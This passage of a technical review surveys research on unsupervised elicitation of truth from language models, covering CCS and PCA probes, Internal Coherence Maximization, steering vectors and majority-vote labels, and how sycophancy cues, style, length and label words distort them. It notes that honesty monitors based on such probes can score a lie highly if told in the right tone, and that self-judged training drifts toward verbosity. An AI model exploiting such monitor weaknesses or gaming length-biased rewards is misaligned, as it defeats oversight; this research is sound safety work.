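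Laurito and colleagues repeated these tests on smaller models, mainly Mistral-7B. Random words again reduced CCS to 0.53 accuracy and PCA to 0.51, while a probe trained with labels reached 0.94, so the sentiment was still easy to read from the activations. With Alice's stated opinion, CCS scored 0.56, PCA 0.68 and the label-trained probe 0.85. They describe her opinion as a weaker distraction across their models than in the original experiments.

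Alice's implied opinion had no such effect on the CCS probes on Mistral-7B. None of them tracked it, and most were highly accurate. It did lower the accuracy of the model's own answers on company texts, from 0.96 to 0.39. In this case the unsupervised probes did what Burns and colleagues had hoped, and recovered correct answers from a model whose outputs were wrong. Laurito and colleagues think the likeliest reason for the different result is that Mistral-7B is smaller and does not represent Alice's implied opinion as prominently. If they are right, distractions of this kind could become more common as models improve.

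They found TruthfulQA too ambiguous and its results too variable to support a conclusion, so they tested the prompts on a dataset of true and false claims instead. CCS scored 0.66 with the plain prompt, 0.74 at best with the literal prompt and 0.76 with the professor prompt. The label-trained probe scored 0.81 with all three, so a linear probe could separate true from false claims equally well under every prompt. The unsupervised methods found that separation more easily under some prompts than others.

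### Stress tests on newer models and more methods

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, asked whether the problem extends beyond CCS and its relatives. For the tests with competing features they used Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, and had it judge statements as true or false without any written reasoning. They compared several kinds of method:

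- Zero-shot prompting scores a statement by how much more probable the model makes "True" than "False" as the next token.
- Bootstrapped few-shot prompting has the model label a set of examples, puts those labels into the prompt, and relabels the examples over several rounds.
- CCS and PCA probes use no labels.
- Easy-to-hard probes learn from labelled statements that one number is larger than another, and are then applied to the harder task.
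- Few-shot prompts and probes with correct labels for the task itself give ceilings.

The main test used GSM8K, a dataset of mathematical word problems. Each problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, both sampled from language models, and the model had to judge whether the first was more correct than the second. Canavan and colleagues gave one randomly chosen solution in each pair an additional feature. In the sycophancy version, they added to the prompt that the user wasn't sure but that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched the chosen solution. In the punctuation version, the chosen solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops. In the third version, the chosen solution was in the past or future tense.

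Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, compared with the unmodified problems, when the prompt included a professor's answer. Most stayed within 5 points when the punctuation was altered and within 2 when the tense was altered. Canavan and colleagues hypothesise that the professor's view is the most salient of the three features to the model. The ordering fits that explanation, but they infer salience from the size of the drop rather than measuring it separately. Unlike punctuation or tense, a professor's answer is evidence about the correct answer in ordinary text, so some of the loss may come from a change in what the model represents as true rather than from the probe finding a different feature.

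Two further tests used datasets in which the competing feature was already present. LIAR contains political statements labelled for factual correctness and for political stance, and the two sets of labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's predictions agreed more with the stance labels than with the factual ones, as they should. When the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct, the predictions of every method except ensembles of PCA probes still agreed more with the stance labels. Someone who tested only the first prompt would have concluded that the methods find the feature specified in the prompt.

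Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the predictions of every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. These two tests are harder to dismiss than "Banana" and "Shed" because both features are ordinary properties of the text, and a designer could want either.

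### Unbalanced training sets and questions without an answer

A designer without labels can't know how many training examples are correct, so Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. They then measured how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones in a separate test.

There is reason to expect CCS and PCA to fail when the solutions are all correct or all incorrect. If every solution is incorrect, for example, every text that ends in "True" makes a false claim and every text that ends in "False" makes a true one, so subtracting the average activation for each ending should remove the information about truth along with the ending. Both methods did perform significantly worse with all-correct sets than with balanced ones, but they performed about as well or better with all-incorrect sets. Canavan and colleagues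 call the second result surprising and do not explain it.

Centring removes only the average, which may explain the result. Suppose the model represents three incorrect solutions with truth values of $-3$, $-2$ and $+1$, the last because the model misclassifies that solution as correct. After centring, the values are about $-1.7$, $-0.7$ and $+2.3$, which still vary along the truth direction. Incorrect solutions range from obvious blunders to plausible slips, so they may vary more along it than correct ones. No experiment has tested this explanation, and relying on the result for other tasks would be risky.

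The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims that have no factual answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Here the model was Llama 3.1 70B. An ideal method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and political claims something in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this with a ratio,

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2},$$

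where $G$ and $P$ are the scores for the mathematical and political items, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, the ratio is 50%. If political scores cluster tightly around the mathematical average, it approaches 100%.

Some methods separated correct from incorrect solutions well, with an AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one) above 0.8. But every method without labels for the task had a relative confidence below 60%, which means, if the averages are equal, that the political scores vary more than two-thirds as much as the mathematical ones. Bootstrapped prompting, for example, ranked the solutions well but also gave confident scores to the political items. CCS failed in a different way. It separated the items by the dataset they came from, which is again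 a prominent feature instead of truth, although Canavan and colleagues concede that such a sharp difference between the two kinds of items is unrealistic.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

The most impressive results for unsupervised elicitation come from a method that does not use a direction. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that a base model finds coherent and then trains the model on them. They argue that it addresses the weakness Farquhar and colleagues found in CCS, because it requires more of the labels than logical consistency. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

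$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) - I(D).$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how much probability the model assigns to each label when the prompt contains all the other labelled examples, $D_{-i}$. The term $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both being labelled true.

Predictability dominates this score. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9, their log-probabilities sum to $-0.42$, and if it gives each 0.6, they sum to $-2.04$. With the starting value of $\alpha = 50$, the first set scores 81 points more, while a contradictory pair lowers the score by only 2. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so their algorithm also repairs them directly. It starts with a few random labels (typically eight), then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label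 the model finds most probable given the others, and fixes any contradiction. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes even if the score falls, to avoid getting stuck.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting labels for GSM8K, and the 70B model for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. The Alpaca task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. The fourth task was to judge which of two blog posts was more likely to be by a man. The table gives test accuracies in per cent. The CCS figures are for the best layer and sign, and finding these requires labels.

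| Task | ICM labels | Labels from outside the model | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 (benchmark) | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 (benchmark) | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 (one annotator per example) | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 (benchmark) | not reported |

Human annotators were correct about 60% of the time on the blog posts, so ICM drew out an ability that the model could not have learned from their labels.

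Wen and colleagues also used a scaled-up version to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on these labels, and then used that model to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. On average, a separate reward model used in production rated this assistant as highly as one trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code. The reward model trained on ICM's labels was less accurate on average than the one trained on human labels, which scored 0.66 on two difficult test sets where most of the other reward models were near chance.

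In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were only as accurate as the ICM labels, then used each set as examples in prompts. The ICM labels gave substantially better results. Wen and colleagues suspect that the ICM labels agree better with the model's own understanding of the task. This agreement would help when the model's concept matches the designer's, but it also implies that the errors in ICM labels are systematic and specific to the model.

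Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM should fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and that poem always counted as the better one. Llama 70B was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. They conclude that the method can't elicit a concept unless it is salient to the model. This is a weak objection to ICM in particular, since nothing in the task reveals the preference for the sun and no method without labels could have succeeded. It does show that coherent labels need not match the intended property, because labels based on some other idea of a good poem could be equally coherent.

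The poem task does not test what happens when a salient wrong feature competes with the right one, as in LIAR. Canavan and colleagues did not run ICM, or any method that fine-tunes the model. The nearest method they tested was bootstrapped prompting. They cite *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, for the finding that this simpler method produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception on Civil Comments, but on LIAR it still labelled statements by political stance. ICM could also fail on LIAR, because a model that recognises political stance can predict stance labels from one another, and ICM's logical checks would not rule those labels out.

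### How far the remedies help

Laurito and colleagues proposed removing distracting features before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, averages the two activations in each pair, clusters pairs with similar averages, then centres each cluster separately and rescales it to unit variance. If two words shift the "Yes"–"No" difference in opposite ways, centring over the whole dataset cannot remove their effects, but centring within each cluster does if the clusters separate prompts with one word from those with the other. The difference between true and false claims remains as long as each cluster contains both.

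Cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77 and that of PCA from 0.51 to 0.81 in the experiment with random words. With Alice's stated opinion, it raised CCS from 0.56 to 0.77, but PCA only from 0.68 to 0.69. It made no real difference to the effect of prompt wording, where there was no planted feature to remove. When Canavan and colleagues applied it to GSM8K with the professor's answer, neither CCS nor PCA improved appreciably. This may be because the professor names a different number in each problem, so agreement with the first or second solution may not form clusters as clean as those of two repeated words.

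Canavan and colleagues hoped ensembles would help, since truth may be among the salient features even if it isn't the most salient. They combined 128 or 256 random probes or principal components in two ways. Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time and reverses any that disagrees with the current ensemble on at least half of the examples. The other scheme gives more weight to probes that do well on easy labelled data. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods to favour factual correctness on LIAR when that was the target, but no ensemble was reliable across the tests. Rescaling the probes so that none dominated through its variance made results worse on the sycophancy data, which suggests that high variance isn't the whole problem.

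They also combined the unlabelled hard task with labelled easy statements, either through the weighting just described or by adding a supervised loss to the CCS loss. They hoped that the hard task would supply the candidate features and the easy labels would exclude those unrelated to truth. The result is no longer label-free, although the labels are easy to obtain. These combinations sometimes did better than the hard task or the easy labels alone, but none consistently overcame the competing features.

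Easy labels can also teach the wrong feature. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines published truth probes that were trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements. Accuracy was 0.07 for a model with 13 billion parameters and 0.55 for one with 70 billion. The 0.07 is far worse than guessing, which would be expected if the probe had learned whether the first number is larger instead of whether the statement is true. Training on both kinds of statement worked much better, with an accuracy of 0.97 on Spanish–English translations for both models. However, in preliminary tests on GSM8K with added features, Canavan and colleagues found that including more easy datasets gave about the same results as "larger than" alone.

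Labels cannot separate truth from a feature that coincides with it in every labelled example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports this problem in probes fitted in contexts where the model follows its instructions. These probes cannot distinguish the truth from the answer the context prescribes, even though the truth remains linearly recoverable from the activations.

### What carries over to directions built from samples

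Only some of these experiments used text written by a model. Farquhar and colleagues and Laurito and colleagues added words or sentences to existing datasets, and the LIAR and Civil Comments tests used existing statements and comments. Language models wrote the poems about the sun and the GSM8K solutions, but the experimenters used known answers to select one correct and one incorrect GSM8K solution per problem. None of the experiments built a direction by contrasting a model's own better and worse samples. All the probes ran on models with at most 70 billion parameters.

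The results apply most directly to methods such as AlignEZ that extract a direction by singular value decomposition, because this decomposition, like PCA, favours large differences.

A difference of means, by contrast, would cancel out "Banana" if the samples were sorted correctly, because the planted features had no correlation with truth and so would be equally common on both sides. For this kind of direction, the experiments matter mainly because they show how a model might sort the samples. Suppose a model compares pairs of solutions and ranks the correct one higher in 60% of pairs, but the one the professor endorses higher in 80%. Correct solutions then make up 60% of the positive side and 40% of the negative side, a gap of 0.2. Endorsed solutions make up 80% and 20%, a gap of 0.6, which is three times as large even though endorsement was random with respect to truth.

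## Style, format and length in sampled contrasts

When a model writes the samples itself, distracting features can appear without anyone planting them. An instruction to be helpful can change a response's style as well as its helpfulness, and a rule for picking the better response can favour long or neatly formatted ones. How strongly the direction reflects these features depends on the sorting rule and on the token positions where the designer reads the activations.

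### How surface properties get in

Persona prompts sometimes ask for a style outright. AlignEZ's keywords for writing tasks, "creative" and "dull and boring", describe tone and vocabulary, and a model told to be dull may also write less. The keywords "honest" and "dishonest" do not mention style, but the model may still hedge more or sound more earnest when writing as the honest assistant.

*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses a typical sampling procedure. For each trait, it asks 40 questions under prompts that call for high or low expression of the trait and samples three responses to each, of up to 1,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-mini scores every response for the trait and for coherence. These scores can confirm that the trait is present on one side, but they don't measure other differences, so two responses could get ideal scores even if one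 were ten times as long as the other.

Self-judging, as in SIMS-PR, has a similar weakness. If a model can't check the claims in two responses, it may choose between them based on visible qualities such as fluent sentences, headings and apparent thoroughness. Model judges also tend to favour long answers.

Format can affect the labels in a majority vote, because a program has to extract the final answers. Suppose five of eight responses give 42 in the expected form, two give 42 in a form that the program can't read, and one gives 41. If unreadable answers count as mismatches, three responses are labeled negative, and two of them are wrong only in format. A vector trained on these labels steers the model toward presenting answers in the expected form, which could raise benchmark accuracy without improving the model's mathematics.

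The choice of token position adds further differences. Like AlignEZ, contrastive activation addition reads only the last token, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains. This suits multiple-choice data, where the text ends with the chosen answer. A sampled response may end with a full stop, a question to the user, or an unfinished sentence if it reaches the length limit. Attention lets the final activation carry information from the whole response, but that activation also reflects the last token and the model's prediction of the next one. If half of the helpful responses and a tenth of the harmful ones hit the limit, the proportion cut off mid-sentence differs by 0.4 between the two sides, and this becomes part of the difference of means.

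*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes a more basic version of this problem. Reading activations at a fixed position often picked up padding or the end-of-sequence token, so the study instead read them at the closing parenthesis of the selected answer, a landmark with no equivalent in free text.

Averaging over all the tokens of a response avoids the dependence on its ending, but it can give long responses more weight. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in pooling all the tokens on each side of the contrast instead of first averaging within each response. If one side contains a formal response of 300 tokens and an informal one of 100, 75% of its pooled tokens come from the formal response.

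### How the scoring rule can reverse a contrast

A designer who sorts by the model's confidence has to decide how to score a whole response, and length affects that score directly. Suppose answer A has 20 tokens with an average log-probability of $-0.5$, and answer B has 60 tokens with an average of $-0.3$. Their totals are

$$20 \times (-0.5) = -10 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 60 \times (-0.3) = -18.$$

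The total ranks A higher, since A is about 3,000 times as probable as B ($e^8 \approx 2{,}981$). The mean ranks B higher, because B's tokens are more probable on average. This pair therefore contributes $h(A) - h(B)$ to the direction under the total and $h(B) - h(A)$ under the mean. If every pair were like this one, the two rules would produce opposite vectors from the same samples. The total would give a vector that steers the model towards short answers and the mean one that steers it towards long answers, and at most one could point towards the truth.

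The total automatically penalises length. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that the probability of a sequence is a product of factors below one, so each extra token lowers it. B would have the higher total only if the average log-probability of its tokens were above $-10/60 \approx -0.17$.

Taking the mean removes this penalty, but the score can still depend on length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how strongly several confidence scores correlate with response length, including perplexity, which rises as the mean log-probability falls. The correlation between perplexity and length was 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and $-0.42$ for Mistral-7B, so longer answers tended to have a lower mean log-probability in Llama and a higher one in Mistral. These correlations are across different questions, while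 a designer would compare several answers to the same question, so they don't show exactly what sorting by the mean would do. They are still a reason to check the relationship separately for each model.

A third score produced a large preference for long responses. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, started with a model trained on human preferences by direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. They then scored each new response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by how much that training had raised its probability:

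$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model before that training, and $\beta$ a scaling constant. They took the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. Winners were on average 1,031 characters longer.

Chen and colleagues link this length bias to human annotators' preference for verbose responses. The log-ratio may add to the bias because it is summed over tokens, so a gain of 0.01 per token comes to 0.2 over 20 tokens and 3 over 300. Subtracting a penalty of 0.023 per character changed the average length difference to $-21$ characters. Chen and colleagues used the pairs to train the model further and did not extract a direction. Their method also isn't label-free from the start, because it depends on the original preference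 data. Even so, they directly measured how a model's own score can sort its own samples by length.

The model's probabilities can influence a direction even when people supply the labels. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), vectors built from correct-minus-wrong contrasts pointed in opposite directions when projected, depending on which answer the model assigned a higher probability.

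### A vector that captures one word

A confound can be as small as a single output word. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on simple logical relations. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", and "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". The model answered "entailment" almost every time. On a test set of 16,384 items, it labelled none of the 4,957 contradictions correctly, but its overall accuracy was about 70% because most items were entailments.

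According to an appendix, the steering vector came from 100 contradictions that the model got right, with worked examples in the prompt, and 100 that it got wrong. Both sets contained the same kind of question, but each success ended with "contradiction" and each failure with "entailment". The difference of means therefore included the model's tendency to answer with one word rather than the other, as well as anything it captured about reasoning.

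When the experimenters applied the vector only to contradictions, accuracy on them rose to 100%. This result alone doesn't show that steering repaired the model's logic, because a vector that promotes the word "contradiction" could also produce it. The study's cross-rule transfer test therefore uses related rules that the model already handles well. Those answers should stay correct if the vector improves reasoning, but become wrong if it only promotes the word.

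Steering reduced accuracy on 500 entailments from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the steered model answered "contradiction" to 298 of them. A vector extracted by principal component analysis reduced accuracy to 44.2%. In a test on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, a vector built from the model's failures reduced accuracy to 35.4% on items where it had been at least 95%.

Further controls support the same explanation. Adding the vector only at the label token recovered all the contradictions, while adding it only during the preceding reasoning recovered none. On three other reasoning benchmarks, steering gave exactly the same accuracy as adding a constant to the logit of the label word. In a DeepSeek model, steering raised nominal accuracy to 94–100%, but the individual answers showed that it had mainly made the model produce a label in the required format.

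Another control randomly reassigned the success and failure labels before building the vector. This vector still turned every "entailment" answer into "contradiction", although random vectors of the same length had no such effect. The study attributes this to the overlap between success and the label word. That explanation is incomplete, because random reassignment should remove the overlap on average. A small chance imbalance along the label direction might be enough to change the answers, since the method rescales every vector to the same length, but the sign of that imbalance would be random.

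The study also did not measure the cosine between the steering vector and the directions for the label words. The text describes steering strengths of 0.5 and below as too weak to recover the contradictions, but the reported scores are perfect from 0.25 to 1.0 and collapse at 1.5. The transfer result is clear at the chosen strength of 1.5, but it is less certain whether a weaker vector could help without doing damage.

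These vectors are supervised, because known answers determined which attempts counted as successes. A label-free rule would have the same problem if it sorted responses largely by one word or phrase. This is likely to happen with refusals. If the "harmless" side of a contrast consists mostly of refusals, the vector may mainly promote refusal wording. According to the study, a safety intervention of this kind would leave the model's harmful capabilities in place.

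### Counting irrelevant features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to see what a steering vector contains besides the intended property. These networks learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a text description based on the passages that activate it, so researchers can judge whether the feature is related to the intended property.

In *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built difference-of-means vectors for five behaviours in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including sycophancy and hallucination, using 50 labelled multiple-choice pairs for each. They then listed the sparse autoencoder features that were more active on the positive side, and GPT-4o-mini judged each feature's relevance to the behaviour from its description. On average, it judged 7.6 features relevant and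 104, or about 93%, irrelevant. For hallucination, it judged only 2 of 90 features relevant. For myopic reward, the tendency to prefer immediate rewards, the relevant features included urgency and limited time, and the irrelevant ones included numeric values and expressions of gratitude.

This count includes every feature whose average activation was higher on the positive side by any amount. A hundred tiny differences could matter less than a few large ones, so the count doesn't mean that 93% of the vector is irrelevant. Many of the differences may come from chance variation among the 50 pairs. More pairs would shrink those differences but might not reduce the count much, because even a very small positive difference qualifies. The relevance judgements also depend on a language model and on short descriptions.

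Subtracting a weighted average of the irrelevant features improved steering modestly, raising the average success rate from 45.6% to 49.2%, or nine more successes in 250 test questions. Adding relevant features that the 50 pairs had missed raised it to 52.8%, and doing both raised it to 56.4%. In this experiment, missing features limited the vectors more than irrelevant ones did, although the subtraction may have removed only part of the irrelevant content.

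*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) amplifies the features that differ most between positive and negative responses relative to their variance, whatever those features mean, and then rebuilds the vector. Success rates on Llama-3.1-8B rose by 2 to 16 percentage points, and amplifying other features generally lowered them. However, if the positive responses are always longer, a length feature scores high and the method amplifies it.

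Hiramatsu and colleagues contrasted highly unsafe texts with safe ones and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between their activations. The resulting "unsafe" vector contained components related to refusing requests, and removing them changed the steered model's behaviour. A plausible reason is that unsafe requests make an instruction-tuned model more inclined to refuse, so harmful content and refusal occur together in its activations. All three of these studies used labelled data, and there is no obvious reason to expect cleaner vectors from sorting by a model's own judgement.

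### Length as a shortcut

Length can help predict correctness, which makes it harder to notice as a confound. *The Illusion of Progress* evaluated methods for detecting hallucinations (fluent but false statements) in two models' answers to three sets of factual questions. GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers as correct or incorrect. The table gives average AUROC values (0.5 is chance). Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, and Eigenscore measures how much their internal activations differ.

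| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in their lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

On Mistral, average length did better than every detector tested except semantic entropy. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, so a method that uses a model's internal states can still depend heavily on length, which is visible in the output.

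Santilli and colleagues compared eight methods across four models and four datasets, and length baselines came last when a language model judged correctness. Length did well only when they measured correctness by overlap with a reference answer or similarity to it, and those measures themselves depend on length. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Santilli and colleagues tested the length of a single answer. That is also the weakest score for Llama in the table, where the better length scores use several answers. Length is a useful clue in some settings, but it isn't a reliable substitute for a detector in general.

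In these question-answering tests, wrong answers tended to be longer. Training on self-judged responses to general instructions instead favors longer responses. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) had Llama 2 70B score its own responses, then trained it on the better and worse ones. Average response length grew from 1,092 to 1,552 to 2,552 across three successive models, and the paper acknowledges that length may have contributed to the measured gains. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also found that such training made models too verbose without a control for length. A direction for "better responses" could therefore point toward longer responses in one setting and shorter ones in another.

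There is little direct evidence on directions built from a model's own samples. The length experiments concern detectors or further training, and studies of what steering vectors contain mostly use labelled data. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) built vectors from 200 sentence pairs per personality trait, matched for length, topic and syntax, but these were constructed sentences, not responses sampled under opposed prompts. No published experiment seems to compare a direction built from length-matched samples with one built from unmatched samples of the same model. The mechanisms are well supported, but without such a comparison it is unknown how much of a typical self-sampled direction consists of length or style.

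The size of the gap between the two sides doesn't help to estimate that share, because a confound can also widen the gap. It may not even predict whether a vector will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the two sides were and how well steering worked.

### When style is part of the intended property

A designer can argue that some differences in style, format and length belong in the direction. A clear, well-organised explanation is more helpful than a confusing one with the same facts, so a helpfulness direction that left out clarity would be incomplete. For AlignEZ's writing task, style is most of what the designer wants.

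*Self-Rewarding Language Models* offers some evidence for this view. Its authors blindly compared pairs of responses to 50 instructions, and the later, more verbose models had a larger advantage over the baseline. The raters may have shared the model's bias toward long answers, but a product meant to please such readers would still have improved.

The defence works when people would value the stylistic change even if the content stayed the same, and when the designer uses the direction only for steering. Clarity often meets the first condition. Extra length meets it for some questions but not for others, such as a request for a date. This is a problem for a fixed vector, which pushes every response the same way.

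The defence fails when the intended property is truth or correctness, because a false answer can be just as clear as a true one. For example, the self-rewarding models' win rates improved in most categories of instruction but not in mathematics and logical reasoning, and their accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 59.3% and then 57.7% across the three models. The defence also fails for a probe, because a monitor that scores honesty partly by tone will give a high score to a lie told in the right tone.

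Penalising a style may not isolate the intended property. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on correct answers written in concise and verbose forms. An older model favoured the verbose answers. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove that preference, favoured concise answers instead and could score a concise wrong answer above a correct one.

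## Confidence, majority agreement and the model's existing errors

Majority votes and confidence scores avoid some of the problems with style because they depend on which answer a model gives most often or most confidently, not on how well a response reads. But if that answer is wrong, the label puts the error on the "good" side of the contrast, and sampling more responses makes this worse.

### When a majority vote gives the right label

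Vakada and colleagues state a condition under which majority voting works. For a question $x$, let $p(a \mid x)$ be the probability that a sampled response ends in answer $a$, and let $a^*$ be the correct answer. The answer margin is

$$\Delta(x) = p(a^* \mid x) - \max_{a \neq a^*} p(a \mid x).$$

A positive margin means that the correct answer is the model's most probable one. In that case, with $K$ possible answers and $G$ independent samples, the majority answer $\hat{a}_G$ satisfies

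$$\Pr[\hat{a}_G \neq a^*] \le (K-1)\exp\left(-\frac{G\,\Delta(x)^2}{2}\right).$$

The bound follows from a standard argument that compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. Each sample scores $+1$ if it ends in the correct answer, $-1$ if it ends in that wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is at least $\Delta$, so the wrong answer can tie or win only if the average score falls short of its expected value by $\Delta$ or more. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent bounded numbers is far from its expected value, this happens with probability at most $\exp(-G\Delta^2/2)$. Summing over the $K-1$ wrong answers gives the bound.

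With four possible answers and 64 samples, the bound is about 0.018 at a margin of 0.4 and 0.83 at a margin of 0.2. At a margin of 0.1 it exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 52 samples at a margin of 0.4, 205 at 0.2 and 819 at 0.1. The bound is loose, though. For a question with two answers of probability 0.6 and 0.4, the bound with 64 samples is 0.28, but the vote is wrong only about 5% of the time.

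By the same argument, when the margin is negative, the vote converges on the model's most likely wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.4 and the only wrong answer has a probability of 0.6. A single sample is right 40% of the time, a majority of nine samples 27%, and a majority of 65 about 5%.

Vakada and colleagues found that, on 64 problems from MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority label rose steadily with the number of samples and was higher on problems where the most frequent answer had a larger lead over the runner-up. This lead can be measured without labels, but it doesn't show whether the margin is positive or negative. If 50 of 64 samples give one answer and 10 give another, the lead is 0.625 whether the first answer is right or wrong. Average accuracy can also rise while the labels for some problems get worse, as long as most problems have a positive margin.

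Vakada and colleagues warn that rewards derived from a model's own outputs can reinforce its errors. After training on majority votes, one of their models answered 0 to all 49 age-gap questions in MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images.

### Agreement is easier to detect than correctness

*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) finds the majority answer by comparing internal representations of the model's responses. The method appends six special tokens to each response, averages the model's final-layer activations at those tokens, and scales the result to length one. Training changes only the input embeddings of the six tokens. The training objective pulls the representations of two responses together if they reach the same answer and pushes them apart if they don't, regardless of which answer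 is correct. To answer a new question, the method samples ten responses and selects the one most similar to the others.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Selected response gives the majority answer | Selected response is correct |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99.6 | 92.3 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 91.9 | 74.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 98.8 | 73.8 |
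| MATH (competition problems) | 94.3 | 52.6 |

The method finds the majority answer almost equally well on all four benchmarks, but its accuracy depends on how often the model is right. The two columns are nearly equal on GSM8K, so someone who tested only there could mistake a detector of agreement for a detector of correctness. On MATH, they differ by more than 40 points. Even an exact majority vote is right on only 52.5% of the MATH problems, so the selection doesn't cause this gap. Oh and Lee attribute such gaps to the answers the model generates.

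Agreement is still useful on MATH, where a single response is right only 39.4% of the time. It is also a fairly well calibrated measure of confidence. Majority voting on MATH had an expected calibration error of 0.076, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. An answer that seven of ten samples share is therefore right about 70% of the time. A designer can't use the score to tell which of these answers are wrong, because it is the same for all of them.

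### What a direction from majority labels contains

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the designer contrasts a response that gives the majority answer with one that gives the other. Let correctness add a vector $t$ to the activation of a correct response and $-t$ to that of a wrong one. Let agreement add $m$ to a response with the majority answer and $-m$ to one with the minority answer. If the majority is right, the contrast is

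$$(t + m) - (-t - m) = 2t + 2m,$$

and if the majority is wrong, it is

$$(-t + m) - (t - m) = -2t + 2m.$$

With a right majority on a fraction $q$ of the questions, the difference of means is therefore

$$v = q(2t + 2m) + (1-q)(-2t + 2m) = 2t(2q-1) + 2m.$$

Agreement has full weight at every $q$ because the designer sorted by agreement. Correctness has 80% of its full weight at $q = 0.9$, 40% at $q = 0.7$ and none at $q = 0.5$. Below 0.5 its weight is negative, so the direction points away from correctness. Even at $q = 1$ the direction is an equal mixture of $t$ and $m$, because the two features coincide on every question and the contrast cannot separate them.

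A probe that consists only of $m$ can still look like a fairly good truth probe. In a labelled test where the task is to pick the correct response from each pair, it always picks the majority answer, so at $q = 0.7$ it scores 70%, compared with 50% for chance.

The mixed direction need not do better. Let $t$ and $m$ be perpendicular and of length one, so that $v = 0.8t + 2m$ at $q = 0.7$. On a question with a wrong majority, the majority response scores higher than the correct one by

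$$(-2t + 2m) \cdot (0.8t + 2m) = -1.6 + 4 = 2.4.$$

The probe therefore picks the wrong response on every such question and scores 70%, just like $m$ alone.

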